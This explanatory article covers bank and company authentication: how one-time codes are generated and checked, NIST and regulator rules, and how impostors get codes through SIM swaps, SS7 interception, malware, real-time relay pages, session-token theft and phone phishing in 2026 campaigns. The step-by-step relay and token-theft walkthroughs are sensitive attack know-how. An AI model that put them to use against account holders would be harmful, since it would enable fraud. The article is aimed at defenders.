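# Authentication after generative AI: one-time codes, multi-factor schemes and impersonation

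## What authentication proves and why banks added a second factor

Authentication is how a bank or an online service decides whether the person asking to sign in or pay is the account holder. The customer provides evidence, such as a password, a code from a phone or a fingerprint, and the service compares it with what it has on file. In the early years of online banking, banks worried mainly about thieves who had got hold of a password. They responded by asking for a second kind of evidence, often a short code that works only once and for a limited time, called a one-time code or one-time password (OTP). Generative AI has since made a different kind of fraud easier, in which an impostor holds a live conversation using the voice or face of a customer, a bank employee, a manager or a relative. How well the older defences protect against this depends on what they prove.

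### Authenticators, verifiers and factors

An *authenticator* is something a person uses to prove a claim to an account, such as a password, a phone app or a security key (a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone). The *verifier* is the party that checks the evidence, usually the bank or service. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines authentication as a process in which someone proves possession and control of one or more authenticators tied to an account. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, because the verifier learns only that someone controls the right authenticator. It infers that this person is the account holder, and the inference is wrong if somebody else has gained control.

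A *factor* is a kind of evidence: something you know (a password or PIN), something you have (a phone or a card) or something you are (a fingerprint or a face). Multi-factor authentication needs at least two different factors, and two-factor authentication needs exactly two, such as the card and PIN used at a cash machine. A PIN plus a password is still a single factor, as NIST's *Digital Identity Model* points out, because the customer knows both.

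The third factor, a biometric such as a face or fingerprint, isn't a secret, since anyone can photograph a face or lift a fingerprint from a glass. Temoshok and colleagues therefore allow a biometric check only alongside a physical authenticator. They also require that the system wrongly match a stranger no more than once in 10,000 comparisons. Testers measure that rate with impostors who make no effort to resemble the customer, so it doesn't show how often the system would accept a deliberate impersonator.

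### From opening an account to recovering it

A bank has to decide whom it is dealing with at several points, not only at sign-in. The first is *identity proofing*, which links an applicant to a real person. The identity-proofing volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) splits this into three steps. The service collects enough documents and details to identify one individual, confirms that they are genuine and accurate, and checks that the applicant is the person they belong to. At *enrolment*, the service opens the account and ties one or more authenticators to it. At each later *sign-in*, the customer shows control of those authenticators again. *Transaction approval* requires fresh evidence for a particular payment, even though the customer has already signed in.

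*Recovery* is how a customer replaces a lost phone or forgotten password. Temoshok and colleagues call it "the weak point in many authentication mechanisms". By then the customer has few authenticators left to show, call centres are expensive, and human agents can be persuaded. Their rule is that one factor must never be enough to obtain an authenticator of a different factor. If a bank lets anyone who knows the password register a new phone, the account has only one factor in practice, even if sign-in requires two.

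### The threats the second factor was for

Passwords are exposed to guessing, to reuse, to leaks and to replay. The second factor has a slightly different answer to each.

Attackers commonly guess passwords in two ways. Password spraying tries a few popular passwords against many accounts, while a brute-force attack tries many passwords against one account. If the bank also requires a code, an attacker who guesses the password still can't log in without the code. A six-digit code has a million possible values, and Temoshok and colleagues cap consecutive failures at 100, so an attacker who uses all 100 attempts has about a one in 10,000 chance of guessing it.

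If a customer reuses their bank password at a shop, an attacker who steals it from the shop can also log in to the bank account. With a second factor, the stolen password is not enough, because the bank also requires a code that the attacker can't produce from the shop's records.

Leaks from the bank itself are harder to defend against. An intruder who copies the password file can test guesses on their own computer, with no limit on attempts. A second factor helps if its secret is stored somewhere else, but many code generators work from a secret that the bank also holds, and a deep enough break-in could expose it along with the password file. Temoshok and colleagues require public-key cryptography at their highest level of assurance. The bank then stores only a public key, and the customer keeps the private key needed to sign in.

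In a *replay attack*, the thief records what the customer sends, perhaps with software that logs keystrokes, and sends it again later. This works against passwords because they are the same every time. It doesn't work against one-time codes (the next section explains how devices make them), because each code becomes useless once it has been used or has expired. But one-time codes don't stop a *relay attack*, in which the impostor passes the genuine code to the real bank while it is still valid and unused.

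The second factor works very well against the threats on that list. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that multi-factor authentication can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. More than 97% of those attacks rely on password spraying or brute force, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*, which covers the same year's Microsoft report. If both percentages refer to the same set of attacks, a defence that stopped every password guess and nothing else would already block more than 97% of them. The 99% figure is good evidence that multi-factor authentication stops guessing, but very weak evidence that it stops deception. It also counts attacks, most of them automated and low-effort, rather than money lost.

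Stolen credentials were the most common way into company networks in every edition of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly breach review until 2026, when software vulnerabilities overtook them for the first time in 19 years (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). Vulnerabilities accounted for 31% of cases and credential abuse for 13%. Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from a change of method, so multi-factor authentication can't be credited with all of it. Verizon now separates out pretexting, in which an attacker invents a role or a story to win someone's cooperation, and some cases once counted as credential abuse are now counted there (Security Point Break, 2026).

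### Two early bank rules

The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment* (October 2005) gave the joint view of five US bank regulators that a single factor, such as a password, was "inadequate for high-risk transactions" when used as the only control, meaning those that open up customer information or move money to other people. The regulators gave banks until the end of 2006 to comply, and they ruled out a general extension in a follow-up document that Digital Transactions covered.

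Where a bank's own risk assessment found a single factor inadequate, the agencies let it choose multi-factor authentication, layered security or other controls suited to the risk, so two factors were not mandatory. The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits and was one of the five agencies, said the aim was stronger authentication for high-risk transactions. An appendix described the options available at the time, including devices that showed a new code every 30 or 60 seconds, smart cards, printed grids of characters, fingerprint readers and telephone call-backs. The regulators argued that the code devices hindered replay, because a thief who logged keystrokes would find it much harder to capture a code and use it.

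India started with online card purchases, which the American guidance left out. In *Credit/Debit Card transactions* (2009), a circular dated 18 February, the Reserve Bank of India told banks to add a check based on information not visible on the card. The rule took effect for online card payments on 1 August 2009, and banks also had to alert the cardholder to any payment of 5,000 rupees or more made without the physical card. Presumably the reasoning was that anyone who has handled or copied a card has its number, expiry date and three-digit security code, so the extra evidence has to come from elsewhere.

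At first that evidence was another password. Days before the deadline, CCAvenue's *RBI Enforces Online Security Measures* (2009) told merchants that shoppers would have to enter a Verified by Visa or MasterCard SecureCode password. A fixed password stops a thief who has only copied the card, but a thief who also steals the password can reuse it. The industry later adopted codes sent by text message as the norm, though the regulator had never prescribed a particular factor. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) replaced the 2009 circular with directions that have required two distinct factors for domestic digital payments since 1 April 2026, with listed exemptions such as small contactless purchases. The compromise of one factor must not affect the reliability of the other. Unless the customer uses the card in person, at least one factor must also produce proof unique to that transaction, so a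 card number with a fixed password is no longer enough.

### Device, person and intention

Suppose a customer, Nadia, uses her bank's website to send 4,000 euros to a builder. She types her password, copies a six-digit code from an app on her phone into the website and confirms the transfer. The statement that the bank has now "verified Nadia" combines three claims.

The first claim is that *this device is present*. The bank knows that Nadia's phone produced the code, so somebody has access to the phone or to what it displays. But the phone could be in her kitchen and the browser in another country, with a caller persuading her to read out the digits. Temoshok and colleagues point out that typing a code by hand doesn't tie it to the session where it's used.

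The second is that *this person is present*. If the app requires a fingerprint before it shows the code, a thief who has only the phone cannot get the code. The bank now has some evidence about Nadia herself, but it is indirect, because the phone checks the fingerprint and the bank relies on the result. If the app also accepts a PIN, anyone who has both the phone and the PIN can pass as her.

The third claim is that *this person understands and wants this action*. It can be false even when Nadia is present with her phone and uses her own fingerprint. She may have copied the account number from an invoice that a fraudster altered, or a caller claiming to be from the bank may have told her that the transfer will protect her savings. She would never have agreed if she had known where the money was going. Conversely, if Nadia has lost her phone, the bank will refuse her payment to a real builder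 even though she is the one making it and wants it to go through.

The third claim is easy to misread because of its technical vocabulary. Temoshok and colleagues use the term "authentication intent" for requiring the user to respond explicitly to each request, for instance by pressing a button. This is meant to stop malicious software from using an authenticator without the owner's knowledge. A button press shows that somebody acted, but not what they thought they were approving. They also write that their protections address the theft of credentials, not their willful disclosure. A deceived customer fits neither description well, since nobody has stolen anything from her and she isn't colluding with anyone.

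An older banking practice came closer to proving the third claim. The regulators explained in 2005 that when a company ordered a transfer by telephone or fax, the bank would usually call back the person who had placed the order or someone else at the company. The bank asked for an agreed word, phrase or number and confirmed the amount. Because a person heard the amount and could object, the call caught fraud and also mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point that turned an order for $1,000.00 into one for $100,000.00.

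### Who can impersonate whom

The transfer to the builder also shows that an impostor can imitate parties other than the customer. Four relationships matter for the following sections.

| The impostor poses as | To deceive | Who has to judge | What ordinary multi-factor authentication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer | The bank | The bank's software and staff | A check on the authenticators tied to the account |
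| The bank | A customer | The customer | Nothing on a call or in a message: the bank presents no factor |
| A manager | An employee | The employee | Nothing, if the request comes by call or message and no sign-in checks the sender |
| A relative | Another relative | The relative | Nothing: there is no account and no enrolment |

Even in the first row, the protection is incomplete, because a caller who says they have lost their phone goes to account recovery instead. The problem in the second row is old. In 2005, US regulators observed that most banks did not authenticate their websites to customers before collecting sensitive information, and cited this as one reason phishing worked. NIST's current rules require a service to authenticate itself to the user during an online sign-in, but they don't cover telephone calls.

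Temoshok and colleagues include this kind of deception among their threats. Their examples are a fraudster posing as a bank by email, an office colleague who asks for a password on the boss's behalf, and a caller who claims to be a system administrator. In each example the impostor wants a password and does the harm later by signing in as the victim, which a second factor may stop. An impostor who asks for money doesn't need to sign in, because the victim signs in with all the correct factors and sends it.

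Real-time impersonation makes such requests more convincing. Software can produce a *voice clone*, synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, quickly enough for a conversation, or replace the face of the person on camera during a video call. The impostor can answer questions, react to doubt and apply pressure, which someone playing back a recording cannot do. NIST's 2025 revision added controls for forged media, and its table of threats to identity proofing includes a deepfake video that imitates the person pictured on a stolen driving licence. These controls belong to the first row, where an organisation has documents to compare and software to run. An employee who acts on a manager's familiar voice, or a father who acts on his daughter's, is relying on a biometric without a physical authenticator. Temoshok and colleagues do not accept this even when a machine checks the biometric.

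## How one-time codes are made, delivered and checked

The six-digit code that a user copies from a phone began as a defence against replay attacks, in which an attacker records a password and uses it again. The user sends a new password at every login, so both sides have to know which one comes next without sharing it beforehand over a line that someone may be listening to.

### Lamport's chain of passwords

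In *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* (1981), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport solved this with a *one-way function* F. It is easy to compute F(x) from x, but no one can work out x from F(x) alone in any practical amount of time.

The user picks a secret x and applies F to it 1,000 times, which gives a value written F¹⁰⁰⁰(x). The system needs this value before the first login, and Lamport suggested that the user might copy it down and carry it to the computer centre. The user then works backwards through the chain:

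1. At the first login, the user sends F⁹⁹⁹(x). The system applies F once and checks that the result equals the stored F¹⁰⁰⁰(x).
2. If it does, the system stores F⁹⁹⁹(x) in place of the old value.
3. At the second login, the user sends F⁹⁹⁸(x), and the system checks it against F⁹⁹⁹(x) in the same way.

An eavesdropper who records F⁹⁹⁹(x) needs F⁹⁹⁸(x) to log in next, and would have to run F backwards to find it. Recording more logins doesn't help, because the eavesdropper can already calculate every older password by applying F repeatedly to the latest one. In Lamport's example, an intruder who has seen 987 passwords still can't find the 988th. Stealing the system's file doesn't help either, because it holds only the last password used, which the system won't accept again.

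The chain runs out after 1,000 logins, and then the user has to start a new one. It also needs long passwords. If they were only six digits, an eavesdropper who knew the last password could apply F to all million candidates on their own computer and see which one produced it. *A One-Time Password System* (Haller, Metz and colleagues, 1998) turned Lamport's idea into an internet standard with 64-bit passwords, which users could type as six short words such as "OUST COAT FOAL MUG BEAK TOTE".

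An intruder can learn a password by reading the system's files, by intercepting it, or because the user gives it away or picks one that is easy to guess. Lamport's chain protects against theft from files and interception. Lamport argued that no password protocol can protect against disclosure by the user, since the system can't distinguish two people who present the same password. That would require physically identifying the user, and Lamport gave the example of a voice print. Haller and colleagues likewise claimed no protection against "social engineering" (deceiving people into giving access) or against attackers who interfere with a connection instead of only listening to it.

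### A shared key and a counter

M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues (2005), in *HOTP*, wanted codes that people could easily type and that a device as simple as a SIM card could generate. Their method does without a chain. The device and the server share a secret key K, and each keeps a counter C. The device computes

HOTP(K, C) = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, C))

HMAC-SHA-1, a *keyed hash*, mixes the key and the counter into 20 bytes that nobody without the key can predict. The Truncate function turns those bytes into a code of six digits or more. The server runs the same calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the result with the code the user entered.

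Truncation takes four of the 20 bytes, and the last byte determines which four. M'Raihi and colleagues give an example in hexadecimal, a notation that writes each byte as two symbols and uses the letters a to f for the values 10 to 15:

```
positions 0 to 9     1f 86 98 69 0e 02 ca 16 61 85
positions 10 to 19   50 ef 7f 19 da 8e 94 5b 55 5a
```

1. The last byte, at position 19, is 5a. Its second symbol, a, means 10, so the device starts at position 10.
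2. The four bytes from position 10 onwards are 50, ef, 7f and 19.
3. The device sets the very first bit of these four bytes to zero, because some processors would read a 1 there as a minus sign. In binary, 50 is 01010000, which already starts with zero, so nothing changes.
4. In decimal, the four bytes are 80, 239, 127 and 25. As a single number they make 80 × 256³ + 239 × 256² + 127 × 256 + 25 = 1,357,872,921.
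5. The device divides by 1,000,000 and keeps the remainder, which is the last six digits: **872921**.

The possible values at step 4 don't divide evenly into a million groups, so codes up to 483647 come up about 0.05% more often than the rest. M'Raihi and colleagues show that this bias is negligible and that an attacker who has collected many old codes can do essentially no better than guess.

The two counters can drift apart. If Nadia presses the button on her device and then doesn't use the code, the device's counter goes up by one and the server's doesn't. The server therefore also checks the next few counter values, a range called the look-ahead window. An unused HOTP code stays valid until the server's counter moves past it, so a thief who copies one from an idle device could use it days later.

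### Replacing the counter with a clock

M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, fixed this by using the time as the counter:

TOTP = HOTP(K, T), where T = ⌊(Unix time − T₀) / 30⌋

Unix time is the number of seconds since the start of 1970 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), T₀ is normally zero, and the brackets mean rounding down. For example, at 08:00:00 UTC on 15 January 2027, Unix time will be 1,800,000,000 and T will be 60,000,000. Thirty seconds later, T will go up by one and the code will change. The step can be longer, but M'Raihi and colleagues recommend 30 seconds as a balance between security and convenience.

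The server can record when a code arrives but not when the device made it. If Nadia reads a code two seconds before it changes, it will probably reach the bank during the next step. M'Raihi and colleagues advise accepting codes from at most one earlier step to allow for this delay. Clocks also run fast or slow, so a server may search a few steps in either direction. When it finds a match, it can record how far off the device's clock is and correct for that next time. If a device goes unused for a long time, its clock may drift too far for this to work, and its owner then has to prove their identity another way.

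The device shows the same code for a whole time step, so the server must refuse any code it has already accepted. This protects Nadia only if she uses her code before an impostor does. Otherwise, the server rejects it when she enters it. Temoshok and colleagues allow the service to warn her then that an attacker may have signed in first.

A wider window gives a thief more time to use a stolen code. *Analyzing Multi-Factor Authentication Through Cryptographic Security Properties* (2026) reports an experiment that replayed captured codes after increasing delays, while the server accepted one, two and then four steps on either side of the current one. With one step on either side, the server rejected replayed codes after 60 seconds. The paper concludes that this limit makes real attacks impractical, because a thief would struggle to intercept and reuse a code so quickly. That's reasonable for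 a thief who records codes to use later, but a relay attack passes each code on immediately.

### The key the bank has to store

To check a short code, a HOTP or TOTP server has to calculate the same code, so it must hold every customer's key. A thief who copies Nadia's key from the server can generate all her future codes, and her phone will go on working as usual. Lamport's scheme avoided this risk because its server held nothing that would let a thief log in.

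M'Raihi and colleagues recommend in both papers that the service encrypt the keys with tamper-resistant hardware and decrypt each one only while checking a code. In the 2005 paper, they also describe how the server can avoid storing the keys by calculating each one from a single master key and the device's serial number when needed. But anyone who obtains the master key can rebuild every device's key.

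### Codes that the bank sends

A code that arrives by text message, phone call or email looks the same to the customer as one calculated on her phone, but the bank creates it by picking a random number. The bank stores the number for a few minutes, sends it, and waits for someone to type it into the website. Security engineers call this *out-of-band* authentication when the code travels over a separate channel from the sign-in.

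The bank doesn't need to keep a long-term key for delivered codes, but it has to rely on the delivery. A correct code from an app shows that somebody has access to the key, while a correct texted code shows only that somebody could read messages sent to that number. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026) attributes the popularity of delivered codes to how little they require of users, most of whom already have a phone or an email address. It also lists the drawbacks: the service doesn't control the channel, attackers can take over a phone number or intercept messages, and congestion or a spam filter can delay or block a code.

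Temoshok and colleagues require a delivered code to have at least six random digits, and the service may accept it only once. The customer must finish signing in within ten minutes, which is 20 times as long as a TOTP step. The limit is presumably longer because messages can be slow, but it also gives an impostor more time to get hold of the code. They advise that a locked phone should announce a code's arrival without displaying the code, since a thief could otherwise read it without unlocking the phone.

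NIST's digital identity guidelines ban email for out-of-band authentication. Many people protect their email with only a password, so a thief who knows that password can read the code too. Attackers can also intercept messages at mail servers along the way, or redirect them by tampering with the domain name system. The ban doesn't cover codes that confirm a new email address or help someone recover an account.

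### The chance of guessing a code

The one in 10,000 chance of guessing a six-digit code within 100 attempts assumes that only one code is valid at a time. M'Raihi and colleagues give the general rule for HOTP. If the server accepts s different codes and the attacker makes v guesses, the chance of success is about s × v / 1,000,000. The same reasoning applies to TOTP, where s is the number of time steps that the server accepts:

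| Steps accepted on each side of the current one | Codes valid at once | Longest time a code works after it first appears | Chance that 100 guesses succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 seconds | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 60 seconds | 3 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 90 seconds | 5 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 9 | 150 seconds | 9 in 10,000 |

The times assume that the customer's device has an accurate clock. For guessing, a delivered code belongs in the first row even though it lasts ten minutes, because only one code is normally valid at a time and the limit on attempts doesn't depend on how long the code lasts.

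All of this depends on the service counting failed guesses. *Domijn* (2026), a study of the companies that register internet domain names, found that some set no limit on TOTP guesses and others set one only for each internet address, which an attacker can avoid by switching addresses. The study assumed about 100 guesses a second, with three codes valid at once. Under those conditions, an attacker has about a 66% chance of guessing a valid code within an hour.

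When an account reaches the limit of 100 consecutive failures, the service must disable the authenticator. Temoshok and colleagues chose the number as a compromise, because a lower limit would send more genuine customers to account recovery. Asking for a new texted code must not reset the count, or an attacker could start again as often as they liked. But a successful sign-in normally does reset it. If an attacker who has Nadia's password makes 90 guesses a day and Nadia signs in every day, the attacker never reaches the limit. With three codes valid at once, the attacker has about a 9% chance of getting in within a year.

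To slow guessing, M'Raihi and colleagues suggested in 2005 that the server wait five seconds after the first failure, ten after the second, and so on, so that a hundred failures would take about seven hours. They insisted that the delay apply to the whole account, so that an attacker can't open many sessions and guess in all of them at once. Alerting users to failed second-factor attempts would help too, and *Domijn* notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on web security, recommends it. If the site asks for the code only after a correct password, a run of wrong codes is a strong sign that someone else has the password.

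### "Restricted" codes and the duties they bring

NIST allows codes sent by text message or phone call but classes them as *restricted*, a label for authenticators that it considers less secure and expects to become riskier. It already applied the label under the previous edition of its guidelines (NIST, 2022). In the current edition, the telephone network is the only restricted method left, and NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* explains that some public services still need it.

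An organisation that uses these codes has to assess and accept the risk, and it takes on four duties towards its users:

- It must offer at least one unrestricted alternative that is good enough for the same level of assurance.
- It must tell users in a meaningful way about the security risks and about the alternatives.
- It must cover the additional risks to users in its risk assessment.
- It must have a plan for moving to something else in case NIST stops accepting the method.

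These duties exist because the user shares the risk but may not understand it and can do little about it. NIST also requires the organisation to treat a change of phone number as the registration of a new authenticator. Before sending a code, the organisation should check for warning signs such as a recent SIM change or the transfer of the number to another operator.

NIST wrote the guidelines for US federal services, and other organisations may adopt them voluntarily. They do not bind banks, so a bank that emails its customers sign-in codes breaks no NIST rule that applies to it. Banks answer to their own regulators, some of which are phasing out text-message codes.

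### What a typed code leaves out

A TOTP code is calculated only from a key and the time, not from the website's address, the connection or the payment. Nadia's app therefore shows the same six digits whether she's looking at her bank's website or a copy of it, and the bank will accept them from whichever browser submits them first.

The bank can link a texted code to the sign-in attempt that triggered it. That link doesn't protect Nadia if an impostor with her password started the attempt. The bank then texts her the code the impostor needs to finish signing in, and her account is safe only as long as she doesn't pass it on.

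M'Raihi and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that codes could also let a customer check the bank. She enters one code, the server replies with the next one, and she checks that it matches the next code on her device before continuing. This would expose a fake site that only collects codes, but not one that forwards her first code to the real bank, since that site would receive the genuine reply and could show it to her.

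Temoshok and colleagues therefore don't count any method that relies on typing a code as *phishing-resistant*, a term for sign-in methods that give a fake site nothing usable even when the user is deceived. Making the code longer or having it expire sooner doesn't change this, because neither ties the code to the session in which Nadia types it.

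## How impostors obtain one-time codes

An impostor who already has Nadia's password still needs a valid, unused code. Guessing one is slow. It is usually easier to take over the channel that carries the code, trick Nadia into typing it into a fake page, or phone her and ask for it.

| Route | What the impostor needs | What fails | What the service can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM swap or number porting | The phone number, plus enough personal details (or a corrupt insider) to convince the mobile operator | Only the customer receives messages sent to the number | A recent change of SIM or operator, if the service checks |
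| Interception in the network | Access to the systems operators use to route messages | The message stays secret on its way | Almost nothing |
| Malware on the phone | A victim who installs a malicious app | Only the customer can read the phone | Little, if the impostor works through the customer's own phone |
| Relay through a fake page | A convincing page, and a victim who uses it while the impostor is ready | Nothing ties the code to the site where the customer types it | A sign-in from an unfamiliar browser or network |
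| Asking in a call | The victim's number and a believable reason | The customer can read the code aloud, and it works for anyone | The same unfamiliar sign-in, but not the call |

### Taking over the number or the phone

In a SIM swap, the impostor contacts Nadia's mobile operator, poses as her and says her phone is lost or broken. If the staff believe this, they link her number to a SIM card that the impostor holds. Nadia's texts and calls then go to the impostor, and her phone loses service. She may notice within minutes, or not until the next morning if the swap happens at night. Number porting has the same result, but it moves the number to a different operator.

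An impostor can use a SIM swap to take over a bank account even if the bank follows every rule for texted codes, because the mistake happens at the mobile carrier. The swap also exposes every other account that sends codes to the same number. If one of those services lets people reset a password with only a texted code, the impostor doesn't need the password.

An impostor can intercept Nadia's codes while she keeps her number. Operators exchange signalling messages to locate a phone, so that texts can reach a customer who is travelling. The older signalling system, SS7, was designed when only a small group of operators had access and trusted each other, and it has no reliable way to check who sent a message. Someone with access can claim that Nadia's phone has moved to their network and receive her texts there. The operators can filter out implausible claims, but the bank sees only that it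 sent a code and that someone entered it correctly.

Codes calculated by an app never travel over the phone network, so neither a SIM swap nor interception exposes them. Malware can still steal them if it can read the screen. It can also read texts and notifications if the phone's owner has granted it permission. If the owner uses the infected phone for banking, the malware may capture the password as well, and both factors then depend on a single device.

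### A relay attack, second by second

A relay attack uses a fake sign-in page and doesn't require tampering with the phone or the network. According to TechNadu's summary of an advisory from Okta, which runs sign-in services for other companies, the attacker enters the victim's password at the real service as soon as the victim types it into the fake page. When the real service asks for a second factor, the fake page changes to show a matching request.

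Suppose Nadia is on a fake copy of her bank's website, and her bank accepts both the current code and the previous one. The times below are illustrative, but the pace is realistic. *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* (Diallo, 2026) examines a criminal control panel that can notify its operator of a captured code within seconds.

| Time | Nadia | The impostor and the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 14:04:38 | Types her username and password into the fake page | |
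| 14:04:42 | Waits | The impostor enters both at the real bank, which asks for a code |
| 14:04:45 | Sees the fake page ask for a code | |
| 14:05:00 | Sees a new code in her app | |
| 14:05:08 | Types the new code into the fake page | |
| 14:05:10 | Waits | The impostor receives the code |
| 14:05:14 | Waits | The impostor enters it, and the bank opens a session in the impostor's browser |
| 14:05:30 | Sees the next code in her app | The session is already open |
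| 14:06:00 | | The first code becomes too old, which changes nothing |

The relay takes six seconds, from 14:05:08 to 14:05:14. Because the bank also accepts the previous code, any code Nadia can see on her screen will work for at least another 30 seconds. The impostor therefore has time to spare whenever she types it.

If the bank accepted only the current code, the relay would fail when Nadia submitted hers in the last six seconds of its 30-second window. That would happen about 20% of the time if she submitted codes at random moments, and the fake page could then prompt her for the next one.

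Shortening the codes' lifetime further doesn't solve the problem either. A relay adds about six seconds to the time an honest customer takes to read, type and submit a code. That time varies by more than six seconds between customers, so a limit strict enough to stop the relay would also lock out slow typists. An automated relay would be even harder to stop, because software can pass on the code in well under a second. A texted code that lasts ten minutes leaves ample time for either kind of relay.

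### Why a stolen session outlasts the code

After a successful sign-in, a website gives the browser a *session token*, a long random string that the browser sends back with every request. Without it, the user would have to enter a new code each time they opened another page. But the site normally treats anyone who holds a copy of the token as signed in.

In some relay attacks, the fake site passes everything between the victim and the real service. Security researchers call this an adversary-in-the-middle attack. The token that the real service issues to keep the victim signed in goes through the attacker's server, and the attacker keeps a copy. If a company lets its staff stay signed in for eight hours, the token lasts 480 times as long as a code that works for 60 seconds. Making codes single-use doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't need the code again. Even changing the password may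 not end the session unless the service also cancels the tokens it has already issued.

The Hacker News' *Fake IT Calls Target Executives in Microsoft 365 Data Theft* (2026) describes a group that steals tokens in this way. The security company Arctic Wolf tracks the group as PREY-0058. Its members phone directors, vice presidents and other senior staff, pose as the IT department and send them to a fake Microsoft 365 sign-in. They then use the stolen tokens through internet connections in the victim's area and on the same provider's network, so a check that only flags logins from distant countries would miss them. Arctic Wolf advises defenders to look for a token that appears on an unfamiliar home connection, and for bulk searches and downloads soon afterwards.

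An attacker with an open session can also try to register their own phone or app as an authenticator. If this succeeds, the authenticator keeps working after the session ends, until someone notices and removes it. In the incidents Obsidian Security handled in 2026, attackers took over an Okta account, changed its authentication methods to keep their access, and then moved through the connected applications to steal data. Decipher's *Google Mandiant* (2026) describes a case in which attackers deleted the email telling the employee about the new sign-in method. Warnings about a new authenticator should therefore also go somewhere the attacker's session can't reach, such as a phone registered earlier.

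Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, concluded that no security flaw in the sign-in providers' products caused these breaches. The products accepted genuine credentials, so software updates wouldn't have prevented the breaches.

### Asking for the code in a call

An impostor can get a one-time code by phone, without a fake login page. After using a bank customer's password to trigger a texted code, the impostor calls the customer, claims to be from the bank's fraud department, and asks for the number the customer has "just received". The text is genuine and arrives when the caller said it would, which makes the story more believable. A warning in the text not to share the code helps only if the customer trusts it more than the caller.

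Other genuine messages can serve the same purpose. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Tony, a cryptocurrency investor, lost more than $4.7 million to thieves who used Google's own services to email him from google.com and send an account-recovery prompt to all his signed-in devices. Checking the sender's address would not have exposed the fraud, because the address was genuine.

The bank sees a login from a new browser with the correct password and code. It may be able to link that login to a recent password reset or an unusual payment, but it can't hear the conversation in which the impostor obtained the code.

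### Phone phishing of company sign-ins in 2026

An employee's code can give an impostor access to much more than one account, because many companies use *single sign-on*, in which one login opens email, shared files and other applications. The security company ReliaQuest warned that a single valid session can expose all of these, along with personnel and customer records, without any malware.

Several groups targeted these logins in 2026 by combining a phone call with a relay. Diallo's report describes how one such operation divides the work. At least one group, which Okta tracks as O-UNC-045, uses the operation's control panel, Work Panel. A hired caller picks an employee from a commercial contact database, often already knows the name of the employee's boss, and keeps the employee talking. A manager in the operation watches the employee's progress on the fake page and chooses which request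 appears next. The manager receives the captured passwords and codes, which the caller never sees. Callers earn money for each successful capture and are easy to replace.

Attackers who combine a phone call with a fake login page can adapt to whichever second factor the company uses. If the real service requires a code, the fake page prompts for one too. If the service sends an approval request to the employee's phone, the caller explains why the employee should accept it, which is more persuasive than sending repeated requests until someone gives in.

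Okta has tracked a separate group, O-UNC-053, since March 2026. The group's callers persuade employees to share one-time codes and approve sign-in requests, then steal company data and threaten to publish it, according to Okta's researchers in The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026). The group's software isn't designed to get past phishing-resistant methods such as passkeys.

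From October, the group used legal themes, with web addresses that combined the target company's name with the word "legal". Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, counted more than 70 such addresses from October to late November, each made for a specific target. Unit 42's *Dialing for Data* (2026) connects this kind of phone phishing to the Com, which the FBI describes as a largely English-speaking network of mostly young cybercriminals.

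The security company ReversingLabs found that the fake pages show the copied login only to intended victims and send other visitors to the impersonated company's real login or website, so an analyst who opens the address may see nothing wrong. The domains are also not set up for email. This fits a campaign that relies on phone calls, and it leaves email filters with nothing to block.

Blocking the fake site can still stop an attack. Bridewell, another security company, investigated an attack that began with a call to an employee's personal phone. It failed because a filter blocked the site before the employee entered anything.

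#### The link to INCEPTION

From March to September, O-UNC-053's targets appeared on the leak site of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, one to 28 days after the callers had registered addresses for them. *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site* (Markovic, 2026) reports that police arrested two alleged ShinyHunters affiliates in September and the site went offline. O-UNC-053 kept registering addresses but had nowhere obvious to publish. On 16 November a new site called INCEPTION appeared, listing organisations for which O-UNC-053 had registered addresses six to 19 days earlier.

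Okta concluded that the group had "very likely changed their brand affiliation". It didn't claim that O-UNC-053 runs INCEPTION, and said the callers may only be working with another extortion group. *Inception Extortion Gang Runs Vishing Campaign on SSO* (Reyes, 2026) reports that INCEPTION denies the link. The denial is weak evidence, since criminals have good reasons to hide such a connection. The timing is good evidence that the same companies faced both the calls and the extortion, but it doesn't show who owns the site.

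#### Claims and confirmed breaches

INCEPTION had named 24 companies by 4 December, including Walmart, Costco and PepsiCo. IntelFusions' *New crew claims Walmart, Delta and Roche in 3-week spree* (2026) reported two days later that nobody had independently verified any of the claims. A fake address registered in a company's name shows that attackers prepared to call the company, but it doesn't prove that anyone there gave up a code.

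Delta Air Lines, one of the 24, has since confirmed a "limited cybersecurity incident" involving some customers' data. *Delta hit by cyberattack; lawsuits claim passport info exposed* (Manins, 2026) reports that customers are suing, alleging that about 433,000 records were exposed. Delta considers the lawsuits without merit. It hasn't publicly explained how the attackers got in, so the incident can't yet be counted as a confirmed case of phone phishing.

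On 7 December, Jones (2026) reported in *Roche investigates suspected cyberattack claimed by emerging group linked to ShinyHunters* that the drug company was still investigating the suspected attack and that the attackers claimed to hold nearly three million patient records.

The evidence is firmer for an earlier case. In August ReliaQuest, the same company that had warned about these attacks, confirmed that one of its employees had handed over a password. Markovic (2026) reported in *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* that the company disputed ShinyHunters' claim to have gone further, so a large theft of data remains unconfirmed.

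### Which of these attacks use AI

Most of the company attacks appear to rely on human callers. Silent Push's *Special Alert*, on a campaign against more than 100 organisations, describes the calls as human-led. Operators of the panel that Diallo examined advertise for fluent English speakers, whom they would have little need for if software made the calls. Okta's account of O-UNC-053 also describes the group's operators talking to employees on the phone.

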